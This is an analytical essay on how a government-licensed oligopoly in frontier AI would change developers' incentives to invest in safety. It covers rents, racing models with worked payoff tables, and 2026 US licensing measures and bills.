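# How a Licensed Oligopoly in Frontier AI Would Change Developers' Incentives to Invest in Safety

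## Licences, protected profits and safety spending

A handful of companies build the world's most capable AI models. Since 2023, US senators, policy researchers and some of those companies' executives have proposed requiring a government licence for this work. The purpose is safety, but a licence that only a few firms can get also shields them from competition, which usually lets them earn higher profits. People who study AI policy disagree about how those profits would affect safety. Firms might use them to fund more safety work, or might stop making the effort because no competitors are pressing them.

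*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of the most capable models, collects early American endorsements of licensing. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the Senate that his company supported licensing requirements with risk assessments before release. Jason Matheny, then head of the research organisation RAND, asked senators for a licensing regime. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley drafted a framework that made a licence conditional on testing, risk management and incident reporting.

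The dispute over profits intensified in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes critics who warned that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports a similar worry, that a slowdown would entrench the leading labs just as many others were trying to catch up.

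### The terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. GPT-4 was one in 2023 but no longer is. A *licence* is government permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. A bank in the European Union needs one to operate, and a supervisor can take it away. An *oligopoly* is a market with only a few sellers, like American car-making when Ford, General Motors and Chrysler dominated it. A *licensed oligopoly* has few sellers because others cannot easily get a licence.

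In economics, a *rent* is profit beyond what a firm needs to stay in business. Here, licensed developers earn rents because other firms cannot enter the market. Similarly, if a city caps taxi permits at a thousand, fares rise, and whatever permit holders earn beyond what would keep them driving is a rent.

An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, so the firm has no commercial reason to count it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, use the example of faulty car brakes. The brakes endanger the people in the car, who can buy from another manufacturer next time, and also pedestrians, who had no part in the sale.

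A catastrophe at one frontier AI lab could harm the public and also destroy the whole industry's business. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing labs, each of which counts only a third of the shared danger to the industry when it decides how fast to go. If the three chose a speed together, they would count all of it, but they would still leave out whatever the public stood to lose beyond the labs' own stakes. Limiting the number of firms through licences can therefore reduce the externality between developers without reducing the one that falls on the public.

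### What a licence can attach to

Three quite different arrangements go by the name of licensing.

A *developer permit* applies to the company, as a banking licence does. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) made a case for regulating AI developers this way, with annual spending on research or computing power as a possible trigger. It reasoned that some risks come from the company as a whole rather than from a particular model, such as the risk that an employee sabotages internal safety systems or that the firm mishandles a secret algorithm.

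Under *model approval*, each new model needs the government's approval, much as each new drug does. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers three points at which the government could require it: before training, before the release of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and before the developer lets outsiders use the model over the internet. A developer can use a model internally, or have it stolen, well before any release, so *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argues that a licence to deploy may be inadequate without a licence to develop.

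A *cap* fixes the number of permits, as in the taxi example. The Senate proposals did not include a cap, though *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive* (Frazier, 2026) mentions an allegation that the Biden administration considered keeping the number of frontier firms fairly low.

Only a cap directly limits the number of developers. A developer permit or a model approval is open to anyone who meets the standard, so it reduces the number only if the standard is expensive to meet or officials apply it selectively. Expense alone could be enough, because a company that spends billions on computing could absorb a $200 million compliance bill that would put a start-up out of business. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) predicts that a pre-market licence would be an insurmountable barrier for many would-be entrants, and the essay *Licensing is neither feasible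 nor effective for addressing AI risks* predicts that it would leave frontier development to a handful of companies. Even *Frontier AI Regulation*, which favours licences for the riskiest activities, accepts that regulation can strengthen incumbents and suggests subsidies for smaller developers. The United States has no statute that creates any of these licences, although the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats the current "voluntary" federal framework as a licensing system in practice.

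### What counts as safety investment

Safety investment means the money, computing power and staff time a developer commits, or the delay it accepts, to make harm less likely or less severe. A developer has different reasons to supply each of these, so treating them as one category obscures most of what matters about its incentives.

Some safety spending goes to *private safety*, whose benefit the developer can sell or keep. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives the example of a travel agency whose chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The mistake hurts the agency's reputation, so even without regulation the agency will pay for a model that makes it less often.

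*Public safety* is work that mostly benefits others. One example is research on how AI systems from different companies might interact dangerously. A developer that funded and published it would bear the whole cost, every rival could read the results, and no customer would pay more for the developer's own product. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found none on this topic and 31 on better use of human feedback in training, a technique that began as safety research and turned out to make chatbots more helpful. Published papers are an imperfect guide, since companies keep some work private, and Delaney and colleagues concede that there is no clear boundary between safety research and research that makes models more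 capable. Still, the pattern is roughly what one would expect if companies fund the safety work that helps sell their products.

Safety testing can also delay a release. If a developer holds back a finished model for three months of extra tests, the tests may cost less than the business it loses to rivals in the meantime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the risk as a loss of market share to less cautious competitors. A developer with no close rival would lose three months of revenue and little else. Askell and colleagues note that late entrants do better than pioneers in many industries, a point often missing from the literature on AI races. If that holds for AI, waiting costs less than developers fear.

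A large investment in safety may make AI only slightly safer, so the size of these investments doesn't measure safety. Gan's model illustrates this. It starts from a scenario in which three racing labs put 5 percent of their computing power into safety research and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. The 75 percent figure is an assumption from a forecasting group's worked example, so the model's comparisons between scenarios are more useful than its absolute risk levels.

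If every lab must spend 25 percent on safety, up from 5 percent, safety knowledge accumulates only about 1.6 times as fast, because the model assumes diminishing returns. The labs also race harder, taking computing power away from customers and raising their spending on capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54 percent. It would have fallen to about 6 percent if the labs had kept safety spending at 5 percent and followed a common rule on the pace of research, so an auditor who looked only at safety budgets would mistake the more dangerous outcome for the safer one.

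### The two claims

The strongest case for protected profits is that they give a firm the money, time and motive to invest in safety. Safety work is expensive and much of it earns nothing, so a firm fighting for survival will cut it first. A licensed firm has money to spare. It can also wait, since nobody is about to take its customers. Askell and colleagues note that in a continuing research race, the further ahead the leader is, the less reason it has to trade safety for speed. A licence that brings in billions a year also gives the firm a strong reason to avoid an accident that would lead to its losing the licence.

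The opposing case is that protecting firms from competition weakens their incentives to invest in safety. A firm in a competitive market has to earn its profits from customers, and Frazier argues that customers care about safety. If Lab A and Lab B sell models of similar ability, a corporate buyer will consider which is safer. Without Lab B, the buyer has no alternative. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which considers merging all Western efforts to build human-level AI, lists other pressures that would disappear without rivals. Competitors scrutinise each other's systems, and they publish safety research partly to look more responsible than one another. On this view, a protected firm can keep the money it saves on safety and spend some of it on maintaining its protection. The likely result is *regulatory capture*, in which the regulator comes to serve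 the firms it oversees.

Protected profits do not by themselves give a developer that cares only about profit a reason to spend more on safety. Suppose a safety test costs $10 million and would spare the developer $8 million in expected losses. The developer would skip the test even if it had a billion dollars in protected profits, because the test would still lose $2 million. Those profits could increase safety spending under other conditions. The firm may have lacked the cash for a different test that was worth running, or its managers may care about safety and now have the money to act on that concern. An accident might also make the firm lose a licence worth $5 billion. If the test makes that loss one percentage point less likely, it is worth another $50 million and the developer will run it.

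Competition can reduce safety investment even when customers want safety, which weakens the pessimistic case. In Tsoy's model, a single AI provider sells to several competing businesses. Each business invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because safer AI lowers its costs and wins it sales from the others. But as the number of competitors grows, each business sells less, so it gains less from each reduction in accident costs and invests less in safety. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk. The model also covers competition between businesses that use AI, whereas a frontier licence would limit the number of providers, so the result applies to Frazier's argument only by analogy.

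### Six mechanisms and what would test them

Each of the two claims combines several smaller ones, some of which could be right while others are wrong. They are also hard to test by simply comparing firms, because wealth may make a firm safer, but customers' trust in its safety may also make it richer. The most useful evidence comes from cases where someone outside the firm changed the conditions, as when a legislature opened an industry to new entrants.

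**Racing** means cutting safety investment in order to reach a capability or release a model before a rival. If having fewer rivals reduces racing, developers should test for longer when their lead widens and cut safety work when a rival gets closer. Evidence that two or three firms race as hard as ten would count against this mechanism. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and that participants also responded to their opponent's last move. This supports a link between rivalry and risk-taking, but it doesn't show whether the number of rivals matters, which is what a licence would change.

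Frazier's argument relies on customer demand. If it holds, buyers will leave a developer after a safety failure when they have an alternative, and private safety will get worse once they have none. But if buyers cannot tell a safe model from an unsafe one, or can tell and buy the cheaper one anyway, then demand never put pressure on developers to invest in safety, and shutting out rivals does not reduce that pressure. Even where buyers do respond to safety failures, customer demand explains little about public safety, because customers don't pay for it.

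**Franchise value** is the present value of the future profits a firm would lose if it failed or lost its licence. If franchise value restrains firms, those with valuable licences should take fewer risks, and they should take more once new competition makes their licences worth less.

**Spare profit** is money a firm can spend without endangering its survival. To test its effect, researchers can look for a windfall unrelated to the firm's safety record or its rivals. If safety investment rises afterwards, a shortage of money was holding it back. If the windfall goes to shareholders, salaries or a bigger capability programme, the optimistic claim that protected profits would increase safety spending loses its most intuitive support.

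**Choice of research** refers to which research a firm funds with its protected profits. Spending a rising share on neglected public problems would support the optimists, while only funding more of what the firm can sell would count against them, even if its total safety budget grew.

Having few licence holders can make **enforcement** easier or harder. A regulator can watch three firms more closely than thirty, but it may not dare to shut down one of three, especially if the government itself depends on that firm's models. Regulators show that the threat is real when they suspend the licence of a large firm that breaks the rules, or hold back its next model. If they repeatedly grant waivers instead, the firm can keep its protected profits without doing the safety work.

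## Whether licensing would protect AI developers' profits

Both sides of the argument assume that a licence would raise developers' profits and that the developers would keep the increase. Either assumption could be wrong. A licence won't raise profits if it costs its holders more than it earns them, or if it only keeps out firms that were never going to compete. If it does bring in extra money, chip makers, staff or the government may end up with most of it.

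### The rules in force

The closest thing the United States has to a frontier licence began as a cybersecurity measure, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence.

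Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. According to LawAI, it was in practice an order to end all public access. The models became available again on 1 July.

Next, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request and after telling officials who they were. Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. OpenAI complied with the request but said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default (RANE, *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026).

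Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, argues that these steps together created a licence, though no single one did. A developer that has just seen a rival lose its best products for 19 days is unlikely to treat the next request as optional. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) came to the same view in June. The White House rejects it, and an official denies that the government approves companies' releases in CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The text of the voluntary framework might help to settle the matter, but the administration finalised it in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covers and who has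 been allowed to read it.

Conner is probably right that this is *de facto licensing*, meaning that the government controls who may release a model even though no statute creates a licence. But it has not obviously protected anyone's profits. The known interventions lost Anthropic 19 days of sales of its best models and delayed OpenAI's full launch, and neither kept a new competitor out. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation now consider his ad hoc controls worse than anything Biden proposed. This is weak evidence that they don't expect to profit from the controls, because companies also complain about rules that help them.

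### What the bills would require

The main bill in Congress would not license developers either. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Anyone could still train a frontier model. The licences would go to the independent organisations that check the largest developers' safety measures. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties that grow with the size of the company:

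| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over 36 months | Retain a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

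These tiers put the heaviest costs on the incumbents. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer counts as large only if it meets both the revenue threshold and the spending threshold, so a new lab with billions from investors but nothing yet to sell would be exempt from the audit. Officials could raise the thresholds later but not lower them.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend any frontier developer's model, even a small one's, over an imminent catastrophic risk. A suspension could last up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and up to 90 days on a full one, and it could be renewed. It would hurt a company with one product more than a company with many.

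In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Anthropic asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, but only those from developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that under this draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Independent evaluators would have to check the models, but *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) points out that these evaluators could certify themselves.

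Hashim interprets the draft as a sign that Anthropic put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns. That may be right, but Anthropic would benefit through lighter regulation, which would also benefit its competitors. Nothing in the reported terms would keep new developers out of the market. The draft is also not final. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic's head of federal affairs promises to rewrite the section that overrides state laws and invites further discussion of the blocking power.

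So neither the current system nor these two bills would set a fixed number of frontier developers. Anyone who expects licensing to protect large profits is assuming either a stricter licence than Congress is considering or a mild one that becomes stricter over time.

### How a licence could raise the cost of entry

The economist George Stigler gave the classic reason to expect licensing to protect incumbents' profits. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The state can forbid new firms from entering a market, which a private cartel cannot do, and Stigler predicted that any industry with enough political influence would use that power to control entry. Industries tend to succeed, he explained, because each firm has a lot of money at stake, while the cost is spread over millions of customers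 who each lose too little to organise. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* raises much the same worry about AI, warning that licensing could end up shielding incumbents from competition.

Stigler also expected industries to seek limits on substitutes for their products. He studied the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways. Limits tended to be looser where farmers owned many trucks and where the railways' typical haul was too long for trucks to compete. The nearest equivalent in AI would be incumbents lobbying for limits on *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run them.

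His theory is about who wins politically, and it doesn't say how large the barrier will be. That depends on how the licence raises an entrant's costs. The simplest way is a *fixed compliance cost*, one that stays the same however much a firm sells. Suppose that security, testing and reporting cost any licensed developer $100 million a year, and that a large and a small developer both charge $10 for the same unit of work. (The figures are invented.)

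| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 2 billion | 15 million |
| Revenue | $20 billion | $150 million |
| Profit before compliance | $3 billion | $30 million |
| Compliance cost per unit | $0.05 | $6.67 |
| Profit after compliance | $2.9 billion | −$70 million |

The small developer has to close, find a patient investor or raise its price by almost half without losing any customers. The same compliance cost barely affects the large developer, and the rule can even leave it richer. If the small firm's exit lets the large one charge 5 cents more per unit, it recovers the whole cost, and every further cent is worth $20 million a year.

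This effect is real but matters less at the frontier than critics of licensing tend to suggest. A company with $150 million in revenue would not be building one of the world's most capable models anyway. A serious entrant might spend $3 billion a year, and compliance would add about 3 percent to that. Size thresholds weaken the effect further. The FRONTIER Act would not require the small developer in the example to pay for an audit, because that developer spends about $360 million over three years.

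Discretion may be a bigger obstacle. When officials decide case by case, an entrant cannot work out in advance how much approval will cost or whether it will come. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the administration's approach as case-by-case interventions without clear rules, and Heath (2026) argues in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the June order rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. An unpublished framework makes this worse, because someone deciding whether to put $2 billion into a new lab has to guess what it requires, while Anthropic and OpenAI at least deal with the officials who apply it.

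The government can also use its discretion against an incumbent, as it did with Anthropic. Conner suggests that a president could hold back one company's model while letting through a competitor's, perhaps one in which his family had invested. The protected profits would then go to whichever firm the president favoured, and that firm could lose them after an election. A firm deciding how much to invest, in safety or anything else, would value such insecure profits less.

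*Delay* favours incumbents more reliably. A start-up that spends $30 million a month and has no other product loses $90 million if approval takes three months, while an established developer can keep selling its previous model. The June order allows the government up to 30 days, and the two interventions that followed lasted 19 and 12 days. A well-funded start-up could survive delays of that length, but a statute might be slower. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers, and *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticises how little the Act does to establish the office responsible. However, only very large developers would have to retain a verifier, so a backlog in licensing verifiers would mostly delay incumbents.

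### Whether scale already keeps competitors out

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that licensing would make AI less safe by concentrating the industry, partly because a flaw in one widely used model would spread to every product built on it. They also think licensing would fail to contain the technology, because the cost of training a model of any given ability keeps falling and more and more people will be able to do it.

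These objections have conflicting implications for profits. If capable models spread regardless of the licence, customers will have alternatives and licensees will struggle to charge more. But both objections could be partly right. A licence might stop a law-abiding American start-up from selling to banks and hospitals while doing nothing about a criminal who downloads a model from abroad. The public would then pay higher prices without getting much protection, which seems to me the most worrying version of the critics' argument.

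The usual reply is that the industry would be concentrated even without licensing. Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. A developer pays the enormous cost of training a frontier model once, and each additional customer costs little to serve, so the firm with the most customers has the lowest training cost per customer. The present market fits this argument reasonably well. Conner counts three American labs with a clear lead (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), and they gained that lead without licensing.

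If Vipra and Korinek are right, a licence adds less concentration than its critics fear and less profit than its supporters hope. But even in a market with few firms, those firms may not be secure against competitors. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that OpenAI's share of business spending on language models fell from 50 percent in 2023 to 27 percent in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 40 percent. Menlo has an interest in the result, and the figures exclude consumers, but a reversal that large is hard to reconcile with a settled oligopoly. A tight cap on licences in 2023 could have shut out Anthropic, which led the market two years later.

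A licence would therefore matter most to the handful of companies that could afford to reach the frontier but have not done so yet. A cap on the number of licences would stop them, and a regulator with wide discretion might, but fixed compliance costs would not.

### Who would keep the rent

Even if a licence keeps those companies out, the remaining developers still have to compete with one another, and economic models give very different predictions of their profits. In Cournot's model, firms choose how much to produce and the market sets the price. With identical firms, constant costs and a straight-line demand curve, *n* firms together earn 4*n*/(*n*+1)² of what a monopolist would. Five firms together earn 56 percent of the monopoly profit and three earn 75 percent, so a cut from five to three raises each firm's profit from 11 to 25 percent of the monopoly level. In Bertrand's model, firms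 choose prices instead. If their products are identical and each could serve the whole market, two firms are enough to drive the price down to cost, so a licence that leaves two or more firms produces no rent.

AI developers are probably somewhere in between. Their models differ, and a shortage of computing power limits how many customers any of them can take from the others, which brings the market closer to Cournot. But many customers can switch models fairly easily. Prices have fallen while the number of leading developers has stayed small. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 dropped from $20 per million tokens (fragments of text) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Much of that drop came from cheaper computing and more efficient models, so it doesn't show that margins shrank nearly as much. The figures also concern an old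 level of ability, whereas rents at the frontier come from doing what cheaper models cannot.

Open-weight models limit those rents directly. If a law firm can run an open-weight model for $2 per contract and spends $4 of staff time correcting its mistakes, it will pay at most $5 per contract for a licensed model whose mistakes cost $1 to correct. Once a better open-weight model brings its own correction cost down to $2, the most the firm will pay for the licensed model falls to $3, however few licences the government has issued. American licensing can do little to restrict this competition when the open-weight developer is abroad. Conner lists the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among those developing frontier models, and RANE warns that the American restrictions could help Chinese developers win foreign sales. A developer with a six-month lead over open-weight models would also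 lose a sixth of its most profitable period to a 30-day review.

A government could protect the extra profits from licensing by banning businesses from using unlicensed models, much as the railways wanted limits on trucks. The ban would apply to banks and hospitals at home, but not to customers overseas.

Developers may also spend part of the rent on getting and keeping it. In a standard model by the economist Gordon Tullock, firms compete for a prize by spending on influence, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. With three equal firms and a licence worth $3 billion, each spends about $670 million, so together they spend two-thirds of the licence's value. Real companies spend far less on politics than this model predicts, and economists still disagree about why. Some of AI investors' political spending has instead opposed regulation. In 2025 the venture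 capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a political fund that started with more than $100 million and campaigned against strict AI rules.

The government can take a share of the profits without any lobbying. The James Madison Institute argues that an administration can extract concessions from a lab when official approval is the only barrier to the lab's revenue. Some concessions, such as more testing, might improve safety, but others might be unrelated to it. Officials already seem to be taking over some commercially valuable decisions. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration was choosing which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The developers used to choose for themselves, and according to CNBC they often included major business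 customers.

Chip makers are in a stronger position than most suppliers, because every frontier developer needs their chips and few companies can make them. Nvidia, the largest chip maker, reported a gross margin of about 71 percent for the year to January 2026, so it kept 71 cents of each dollar of sales after the direct cost of its products. The Information reported that same month that Anthropic expected a gross margin of about 40 percent for 2025, before the cost of training new models. The comparison is rough, since Anthropic also rents chips designed by Google and Amazon, but it suggests that suppliers of computing power kept more of each dollar than the developer did. If a licence let developers raise their prices, those suppliers could raise theirs too.

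Developers are trying to change this. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list by Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, that includes $500 billion in computing deals and an in-house chip design team at Anthropic. Amodei called both ordinary business. A cap on the number of developers would also help them, because fewer companies would bid for the same chips, unless the chip makers could sell to other buyers at the same price.

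A cap on licences could also weaken staff's bargaining power. Few people know how to train a frontier model, and developers compete hard for them. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Staff's bargaining power comes partly from being able to leave and start a competitor, as the OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic did. Under a cap, they could only move to another licensee. Developers could then hold down pay and keep more of their revenue, even if licensing didn't let them raise prices.

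## Fewer rivals and the pressure to release first

Licensing could change how developers treat safety even if it didn't raise their profits, because each would have fewer rivals to beat. This racing argument assumes that safety work takes time, that releasing first brings an advantage, and that other people bear part of the harm from hurrying.

Safety work takes time. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* gives a current example. Some developers might be willing to let the US government test a new model for longer than the 30 days in the June order, but each would worry about falling behind if it did so alone.

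It is less clear that releasing first benefits a lab. Late entrants often do well in other industries, and OpenAI lost its lead in business spending to Anthropic within two years. But many people inside the labs believe it does. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to slow development. They said no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Anthropic has argued that a lab pausing by itself would only change who was in front.

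These statements are convenient for companies that would rather not slow down, and the best-known test of them is ambiguous. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, called on every lab to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Felstead attributes this to mistrust, since no lab could be confident that the others would follow. But some labs may have thought the pause was a bad idea. Amodei still thinks so, because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling later ones.

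Most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on people other than the developer, so the developer has less reason to delay release than the danger warrants.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned this argument into a small mathematical model in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

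A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* measures the teams' hostility to one another. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. In commercial terms, *e* is the difference in payoff between coming first and coming second.

Suppose that nobody knows how able any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so cutting safety gains it *εse*/*μ*. The cost is a higher chance of disaster, but that matters only if the team was going to win anyway, so the cost is *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

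*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

and teams choose complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. The number of teams and their hostility appear only as a product. With ten teams, halving the hostility therefore makes the race exactly as much safer as removing five teams would.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

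| Teams | Hostility | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Cutting the field from five teams to three makes the race safer in every column of the table, but keeping all five teams and halving the hostility between them makes it safer still.

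Removing teams can also make disaster more likely. When each team knows only its own ability, the weak ones take the risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. If ability matters a lot (*μ* = 4) and hostility is 0.5, going from three teams to two raises the chance of disaster from 3.1 to 4.7 percent.

The model probably exaggerates how much the number of rivals matters to AI companies. In the model, a team with a one-in-ten chance of winning faces the consequences of its carelessness only one time in ten, so adding rivals weakens its reason to be careful. A real lab that comes second still releases its AI system and still faces lawsuits if the system does damage, which gives it a reason to be careful that does not shrink as the number of rivals grows.

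Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax another assumption, that the highest score always wins. In their model, two states are building a dangerous military technology, and a parameter *m*, called *decisiveness*, sets how reliably a small lead results in victory. A state that is ahead by 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time when *m* is 1 and 98 percent of the time when *m* is 20. A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly increases a state's chance of winning. When *m* is close to zero, the outcome is almost entirely luck and neither state gives up any safety.

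Emery-Xu and colleagues also qualify the earlier finding about information. If two states can see each other's progress, they may discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are nearly level and cut safety drastically. In the case the paper plots, the second effect is larger only when *m* is above about 6. This matters for licensing because regulators tend to demand disclosure. The FRONTIER Act would have developers publish a report on each new model, and in a close and decisive race such reports could reduce safety. The effect may be small for AI companies, though, since they can already test one another's products on the day of release.

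In an extension, the loser's precautions also affect the chance of disaster. Both states then choose less safety, at least when neither knows its own ability. Each state's care slows only itself, but that care now only partly determines the chance of a disaster that would hurt both. The labs in Gan's model had the same problem when each counted only its own share of the danger.

### What second place is worth

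These models suggest that a licence would reduce racing mainly by narrowing the gap in value between first and second place. In an invented example, two evenly matched labs each decide whether to run a safety test before release. Skipping the test raises a lab's chance of coming first from 50 to 70 percent but adds an expected loss of 10 from accidents. First place is worth 100 and second place 20, so the extra 20 percentage points are worth a fifth of the gap of 80, or 16. That is more than the expected loss of 10, so the lab skips the test.

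Now suppose that the number of labs stays at two, but a licence raises the value of second place to 60, perhaps because no third firm can take the runner-up's customers. The gap is then only 40, so skipping gains the lab 8 and is no longer worthwhile. If second place is worth nothing, the gap is 100 and skipping gains 20, which makes it worthwhile again.

The table shows what one lab can expect in each case, assuming that a lab has a 30 percent chance of releasing first if it tests and its rival doesn't.

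| | Second place worth 20 | Second place worth 60 | Second place worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both labs test | 60 | 80 | 50 |
| This lab skips, the rival tests | 66 | 78 | 60 |
| This lab tests, the rival skips | 44 | 72 | 30 |
| Both labs skip | 50 | 70 | 40 |

When second place is worth 20, the labs face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by skipping testing, whatever its rival does, but both would be better off if both tested than if both skipped it. When second place is worth 60, each lab does better by testing, whatever its rival does.

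The labs also ignore the test's benefit to everyone else. Suppose the test would prevent 40 in damage to the public. A lab that skips it while its rival tests gains 6, but the rival loses 16 and the public loses 40. Even without counting the public's loss, the two labs together are 10 worse off.

Protected profits therefore reduce racing only if enough of them go to the firms that come second. If a licence doubled the value of both first and second place, to 200 and 40, the gap would double to 160 and a lab would gain 32 by skipping the test. Second-place firms might earn enough if customers wanted more than one supplier, or if the winner lacked the computing power to serve them all. They would not if the licensed firms sold near-identical models and competed on price.

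Adding rivals to the example barely changes the gain from skipping the test. Suppose there are five labs, each loser still gets 20, and skipping the test improves a lab's odds in the same proportion as before. Its chance of coming first rises from 20 to about 37 percent, so skipping gains it 13.5, slightly less than with two labs. If the four losers share the 20 instead, the gain is back to 16. The number of labs matters here mostly because each loser gets less when there are more of them.

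### Races that a licence might not stop

All of this applies to firms that already hold licences, but if the government caps the number, firms first have to win one. Suppose two labs compete for a single licence worth 300 and the loser has to leave the market. Skipping the test now gains a lab 60 and still costs it 10. The more profit the licence protects, the harder the labs will race to get it. Announcing a cap two years ahead could therefore set off the rush the cap was meant to prevent.

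How much labs rush to win a licence depends on how officials award them. Choosing the labs with the best models rewards speed, while choosing those with the best safety records rewards caution, provided officials can tell whether a good record reflects care or luck. Giving licences to all the existing frontier developers would avoid a contest between them, but companies just short of the frontier would hurry to reach it before the licences were issued. A permit open to anyone who meets a standard creates no such contest, because the number of permits isn't limited.

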